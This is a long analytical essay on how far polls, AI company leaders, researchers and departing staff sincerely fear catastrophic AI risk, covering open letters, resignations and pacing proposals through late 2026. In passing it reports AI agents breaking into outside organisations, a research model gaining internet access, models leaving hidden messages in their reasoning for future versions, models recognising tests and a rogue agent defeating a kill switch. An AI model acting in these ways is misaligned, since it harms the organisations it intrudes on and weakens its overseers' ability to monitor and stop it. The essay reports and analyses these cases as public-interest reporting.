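| Develop AI carefully to manage risks, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | Fox News, December 2025 |
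| Get AI right, even if progress is slower, rather than rush and risk mistakes | 77% | Axios and Harris, 2025 |
| Pause further development to reduce risks, rather than continue for more benefits | 48% | Politico, September 2026 |

The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% want companies to slow down and get AI right. Few people will say they are against getting things right, so this is weak evidence of how much progress they would give up. When Politico's question mentioned the benefits of further progress, 48% supported a pause, 31% wanted to continue and the rest didn't know.

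Support for stopping AI also depends on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, which sounds temporary, and another 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found very few people in favour of stopping AI completely.

Most respondents to the CBS poll wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, and the poll doesn't show which goal people would give up if it didn't. Among Trump voters in Politico's poll, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed one, while nearly half said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

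Still, hardly anyone in these polls wants AI to go faster. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the 2026 polls on pace, no more than 8% thought AI was moving too slowly. Politicians can fairly claim public support for caution, but not for a particular law that the pollster never described.

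### Whether the public is more afraid than experts

The public is much more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. A 2025 Pew report compared US adults with about 1,000 AI experts, using surveys from 2024. 51% of the public but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 17% of the public but 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public is also keener than researchers to slow AI progress. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future.

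The public probably also contains a larger share of people who think extinction likely, though nobody seems to have asked both groups the same question. In the researchers' survey, the mean estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. At most about 29% can have thought the outcome at least as likely as not, because if 29% had answered exactly 50%, another 18% exactly 10% and everyone else zero, the mean would have been slightly too high. The true share must have been well below 29%, since many respondents gave answers above those minimums. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction alone likely. The comparison is rough, since "likely" may mean less than 50% to some voters.

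The order is reversed for disasters short of extinction. The median member of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Even so, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

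The public is therefore more fearful of AI than experts are in its general attitudes, and is probably also more inclined to believe that extinction is likely. But for the one large-scale harm to which both groups gave a probability, the public's estimate was no higher than the experts'. Even so, most voters who think extinction is likely are more concerned about something else, while many AI safety researchers have devoted their careers to that risk.

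## What AI company leaders have said

Leaders of the largest AI companies see the newest models before outsiders do, and they profit from them. They disagree about the danger as widely as researchers do. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives the p(doom) of xAI founder Elon Musk as 10% to 20% and that of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as 10% to 25%. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. Huang's figure covers only a few years, while the other two have no date or exact outcome attached, so their views differ somewhat less than the numbers do.

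### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

OpenAI's leaders wrote of a possible existential risk as early as February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The document lists misuse, drastic accidents and disruption of society as risks, and commits the company to operating "as if these risks are existential". It also rejects a permanent halt to AGI development.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and more and more groups were trying. Stopping them all would take something like global surveillance, they wrote, and even that might fail. They wanted an international regulator that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use, and they suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how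 fast capabilities grow. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* quotes their note at length.

Later that month Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI division, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not. Musk, who founded xAI that year, had signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

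By 2026 OpenAI wanted less outside control than its founders had proposed. In a policy blueprint that June, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the company asked for mandatory government testing of the most capable models but said the testing agency should not be able to "approve or block deployments". This was not a complete reversal, because the founders had proposed an international body for superintelligence, while the blueprint concerned an American agency for current models.

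Amodei became more outspoken as the models improved. In 2025 he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He told Big Technology that he wanted to speak more forcefully because powerful systems were getting closer (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025). Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

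In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, the dangers he named included AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals making biological weapons. He also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about the risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more worried than Amodei, objected that Amodei admitted the danger but ruled out responses that would require sacrifices because others would go ahead regardless.

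In June 2026 Anthropic went further, saying that the world should have the option of slowing or briefly halting work on frontier models so that society and alignment research could keep up. It said that recursive self-improvement had not happened yet but might arrive before most institutions were ready. Transformer covered the statement and reported in the same issue that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed a letter that month urging Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, to guard against biological weapons made with AI's help.

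### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a public warning. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering whether to slow down its most advanced models, according to people cited in ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’*. Huang called Coxon's warnings "deeply untrue" at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, according to an investor in attendance cited in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’*.

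Altman gave Fortune an interview on September 11, published the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. He was not giving his own estimate of the risk. He also said that he would stand up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop, and he ruled out taking the company public in 2026. OpenAI had also discussed pausing whenever it reached a new level of capability, according to Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026).

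Amodei published his essay on September 12. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

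1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The US government might have to exempt them from antitrust law, as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains.
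3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei thought an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want to halt training or technical progress. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, arguing that models in 2023 were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the same years to prepare the laws and agreements that his plan now needs.

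Amodei also wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead over China, so he backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But China has less reason to join an agreement if it expects to stay behind under it.

Altman and Musk replied the same day, in posts that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk said Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk named no policy, and xAI had raised $20 billion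 to speed up its work.

On September 13 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead", in posts quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their motive was purely altruistic, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

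Altman accepted part of this the next day. In the statement summarised in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He warned of losing control of the future to AI, and of letting one person, company or country use it to gain extraordinary power. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases (reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough) before major training runs as well as before releases. According to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he later told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

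Huang was on stage in Los Angeles on September 14 when Trump called him. He put the call on loudspeaker and agreed when Trump objected to slowing AI down. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Huang also praised Coxon's courage and said that laboratories could slow down or pause if they felt they were losing control. Within days he gave CBS News his figure of 0%. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) presents this as a hardening of his position. But his tone changed more than his position, since he had repeated the August advice only days before, and that advice is compatible with thinking that the world will survive 2030.

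Similarly, Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Huang played down concerns about runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Suleyman was more worried. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, he points to an OpenAI incident in which models altered their written reasoning to leave messages for future versions of themselves. This matters because developers read that reasoning to see what a model is doing.

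The leaders did not divide according to whose models had misbehaved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a badly configured test, Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked about it.

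On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The next day Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg were among the executives at the White House when Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI.

### The proposals of November

On November 30 Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests.

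Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This changed what OpenAI said it was prepared to give up, since in 2023 its founders had treated superintelligence as something that someone would build in any case. The promise is hard to test because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code.

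The same day, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a much larger role for the state. He asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and measures to control the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

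Lifland (2026) rejects that position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei's position makes sense only if a year or two of careful work is enough.

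### What the companies gave up

A company that warns of catastrophe but gives up nothing may be sincere, but outsiders have little reason to think so. They have better evidence of sincerity when the company gives up money or part of its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken several such steps by December 2026.

| Step | Possible cost | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ruled out a public share sale in 2026 | Later access to investors' money | It had already told staff to expect 2027 |
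| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Eleven days lost to rivals | A security failure came first |
| OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | The model had failed safety tests, and a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January | At least six weeks' delay | Other research continued |

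The delayed share sale is the weakest evidence. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that finance chief Sarah Friar had told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, so it did not urgently need money.

The pause in training was probably a bigger sacrifice. Altman and Brockman say that it had a "real competitive cost", and OpenAI also put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold to work on security, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports. But the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's November account. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused training to repair the fault.

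Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity on this point, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Lifland's group estimates, however, that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research will continue. The estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic loses, and a sincere company can choose an ineffective policy. Still, if the delay hardly slows the company's research, it probably doesn't reduce its lead much either. Anthropic has also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses new models in AI research. The group expects that doing this throughout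 the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

These steps did not stop either company from competing. ANI cites a Washington Post report that both kept releasing advanced models after the calls to slow down. It would be much stronger evidence if a company spent many months holding back a model it could sell safely, while its rivals sold theirs.

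### Leading in order to make AI safer

Amodei says he builds AI because its dangers depend on who builds it and how. He argues that if many groups can build it, a careful company at the front can make the whole industry safer, because others adopt its methods and compete for the staff its practices attract. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

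Amodei was already working on AI's risks in 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic, which is some evidence that he did not invent his concern to sell a product. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

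Amodei's belief that Anthropic should stay ahead for the sake of safety may be sincere, but it is also convenient for the company. He concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example to some extent even if it isn't the leader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. If the lead is only a means to safety, Anthropic should be willing to give it up when doing so would make everyone safer. If its rivals agreed to a slowdown that outsiders could verify and Anthropic refused to join, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's explanation.

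### Marketing

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions, but doesn't adopt, the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet is also a claim about how good the product is. The timing fits this view, since Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) says Anthropic expected to begin marketing its shares as early as mid-October. On November 19, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest such sale on record.

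Amodei kept writing about AI risk after he had investors' money, which suggests that attracting them was not his only aim. He published the second essay eleven days after the sale, along with a delay to the next model and a call for binding law. The September essay also mentions that Anthropic's own models had been involved in incidents, an admission that would be unusual in an advertisement.

Huang shows that an executive can promote AI's power without warning of disaster. At the Goldman Sachs conference, he predicted $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030. Nvidia sells chips for that infrastructure and would lose business in a slowdown, so commercial motives give at least as much reason to doubt his reassurance as to doubt Amodei's warnings.

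### Rules that hinder rivals

In October 2025 Sacks accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf makes the charge in more detail, arguing that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and audits that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic less than its competitors.

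Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have no such power, and if they earn far less than the staff around them, they may hope to join the company.

Support for rules that bind only other companies would be evidence for this motive. Amodei's November proposals are some evidence against it, because they would let the government block Anthropic's own releases and even its internal training runs. The waiting period would most restrict the companies whose models do the most research. Frontier companies could still benefit as a group if such rules kept smaller competitors out.

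OpenAI's June blueprint would require tests but includes no power to block a release, which suggests that the company wants light rules more than it wants to hinder anyone. Brockman has also donated to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours faster AI development. Proposals in essays don't commit the companies to anything, so what they do when Congress is about to vote on a bill will be better evidence of their motives.

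### Fear of liability

Sacks and Huang both brought up liability but made different claims. Sacks suggested that companies want to slow down because they may face lawsuits after a disastrous cyberattack. Huang told CBS News that companies calling for a slowdown want relief from existing laws and must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Amodei's second essay is evidence against Huang's version. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that new rules should not weaken existing liability and that a company should remain liable even if it has complied with them. His first essay did suggest relief from one law, antitrust, which limits agreements between competitors and has nothing to do with compensation for victims.

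Sacks's version is harder to test, because a company would slow down whether it feared lawsuits or feared for humanity. Fear of liability does not explain why OpenAI's founders wrote about existential risk in 2023, years before the company's agents broke into anyone's systems. A public warning could even help a plaintiff show that a company had foreseen the harm. His argument also holds only if part of what the leaders say is true, since a company faces massive liability only if its products can do massive damage. If Congress limited that liability and the companies then sped up again, that would be good evidence for his view.

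## Warnings from scientists and company staff

Scientists and ordinary employees usually have less to gain from talk of catastrophe than company leaders do, and a few have given up money to speak out. They have warned the public mainly by signing joint statements and, in the autumn of 2026, by resigning.

### The main statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, published the first large open letter in March 2023. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. The Logic, a Canadian news site, wrote that the letter had little effect beyond brief news coverage.

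Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It calls for giving extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't say the three are equally likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, was one of the first to sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence. The next large statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of AI companies in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An early version carries the names of 1,171 employees. By September there were more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

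| Statement | What it asserts | What it asks for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | A pause of at least six months, and a government moratorium if laboratories refuse | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others |
| May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | That the world treat this risk as a priority | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several hundred others |
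| October 2025 | Superintelligence could cost people their freedom, their dignity and possibly their lives | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and more than 1,500 others within days |
| July 2026 | Automated AI research could push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | More than 1,300 employees, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

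The signers of the July 2026 statement asked the US government to help develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate AI slowdown possible. This was less than many readers thought. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down. But a government could fully meet the request by paying for research on how to verify a slowdown, without ever slowing AI down. The statement doesn't mention extinction.

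That made it easy for the employers to agree. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement, but neither had to change anything it was doing.

### How a short text gathers many names

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, deliberately kept the 2023 statement to 22 words. He told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Each measure added to a statement gives someone a reason not to sign. Because this one proposed no measures, both Bengio, who had just called for a pause, and Sam Altman, whose company had not paused, could sign it.

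The October 2025 statement was almost as short, but it proposed a remedy. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that Hinton and Bengio signed again. The heads of the large AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this statement.

People who want different things again signed the staff statement in 2026. Jacob Coxon signed it, and so did Amodei, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Within weeks Coxon had resigned from Amodei's company and accused it of acting irresponsibly. The early version included personal comments from 76 signers, which vary just as much. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger of Google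 wrote only that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about introducing it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years, partly because such a text could get so much support. The signatures show support for the letter's text, but not whether a signer puts the chance of disaster at 1% or 50%.

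### What a list of names can and cannot show

A list of signers doesn't show what share of the people who saw a statement signed it. The 1,300 names on the July statement would be 26% of the employees it reached if it reached 5,000, but only 2.6% if it reached 50,000. Survey organisers know how many people they asked, so Grace and colleagues could at least report that 15% had answered. People who don't sign a letter may disagree with it, may never have seen it or may dislike signing things.

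In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed an opposing letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. The lists of signatories on the two sides are about the same length, so they don't show which opinion is more common.

Anyone with internet access could sign the March 2023 letter, but only employees of certain companies could sign the July 2026 statement, so the drop from over 30,000 names to about 1,300 doesn't mean that concern has fallen.

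The July 2026 signatures showed that some senior staff at AI companies, as well as outsiders and junior staff, feared losing control of AI progress. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Shengjia Zhao of Meta.

A signature is also stronger evidence of concern when signing is risky. Anthropic's employees took little risk by signing a text that their chief executive had signed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took a greater risk by asking for the right to criticise their companies over the dangers of AI. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reports, and the group wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to The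 Spokesman-Review. Confidentiality agreements are another reason not to assume that employees who stay silent are unconcerned.

### The charge of distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the first letter within days. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and left out what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws on transparency and accountability instead of a pause. Bengio heard a milder form of the same objection at Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, where the colleagues who reacted were mostly worried about current harms such as discrimination.

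The criticism was only partly fair to the March letter, which also mentioned propaganda and job automation. It fits the May statement better, since extinction is the only harm from AI it mentions. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. People who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, not how legislators spend their time, so talk of extinction could still distract legislators. The charge of distraction came up again in 2026, when Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* objected that the staff statement came too late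 and left out the harm AI already does.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his posts.

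He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. He called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human level without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

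Some critics called the warning hype. Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise its share price.

Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, made a better objection, that Coxon never said what anyone should do. This is a little harsh, because Coxon wrote that agreements between American laboratories had become more viable and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. But he didn't explain who would impose such a ban or how it would be extended to China.

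Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He said that the risk from present models was low, but he worries about a later system that arises from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

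Hubinger's figure is clearer than most p(doom) estimates because he specified an outcome and a period. But "more than 10%" only sets a minimum, and he could have meant 11% or 50%. Even 10% within a decade is more than three times the 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. This is a fair reply to a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't address Coxon's main point that careful companies are still racing. Anthropic partly conceded that point by supporting a joint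 arrangement.

### Robinson

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the company's main safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches (NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*). He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, finding its faults in use and then fixing them. He told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots but was far too loose for agents that act in the world (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

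He wanted redundancy like that of airports and nuclear power stations, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

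Robinson's case depends much less on what superintelligence would do than Coxon's does. Someone who thinks human extinction is far-fetched can still agree that a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers needs better engineering. Robinson said that loss of control worried him most but was probably still some way off.

OpenAI said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*). It had done both in the two weeks before the essay appeared. But the training pause followed a security failure, and Robinson's complaint was about waiting for a failure before acting.

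### How far to trust insiders

AI company staff see models months before the public does and know how much care their companies take. Coxon said that models recognising when they are being tested was now "just a daily fact" of the work. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check claims like these.

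Company staff have less of an advantage in judging whether superintelligence would kill people, because nobody has seen one. Their predictions about timing can also be wrong. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a prediction that people will soon be able to check.

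People who resign in protest are also unusual, since contented employees rarely write essays about their jobs. A reader who hears only from Coxon, Benton and Robinson will overestimate how alarmed their former colleagues are. Listening only to current staff creates the opposite bias, because some of the most worried have already left and the rest have salaries and shares that depend on the work continuing.

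Testimony from worried employees who have stayed is therefore especially useful. These employees include Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI. Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Benton describes many of his former Anthropic colleagues as terrified, and dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI expressed growing fear to Axios's reporters over several months.

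All this makes it very likely that serious fear is common at Anthropic, at least among safety researchers and senior staff. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because people who feared AI founded Anthropic and it attracts recruits who share that fear. Coxon said many at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. An anonymous survey of technical staff at every large laboratory would settle how common the fear is, but nobody seems to have published one.

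### Bengio's appeal

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work on October 8. He admitted that he had played down warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and he suggested that they might be doing the same. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that a company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals, or China, would handle it worse.

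Bengio acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. Robinson, who left OpenAI, said that he should have stayed and fought for change but had found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Benton took a middle course and joined METR to assess the companies from outside. Bengio also has a stake in whether staff stay or leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that is trying to build safer AI and, he says, is short of staff.

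Bengio repeated the appeal after Anthropic's share sale had made many of its employees rich, telling CBS News that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). If many of them follow his advice and leave, opinion inside the companies will become harder to interpret. Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are very worried and 100 of those leave. The share of remaining researchers who are very worried falls from 30% to 22% without anyone changing their mind.

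## How United States officials describe the risk

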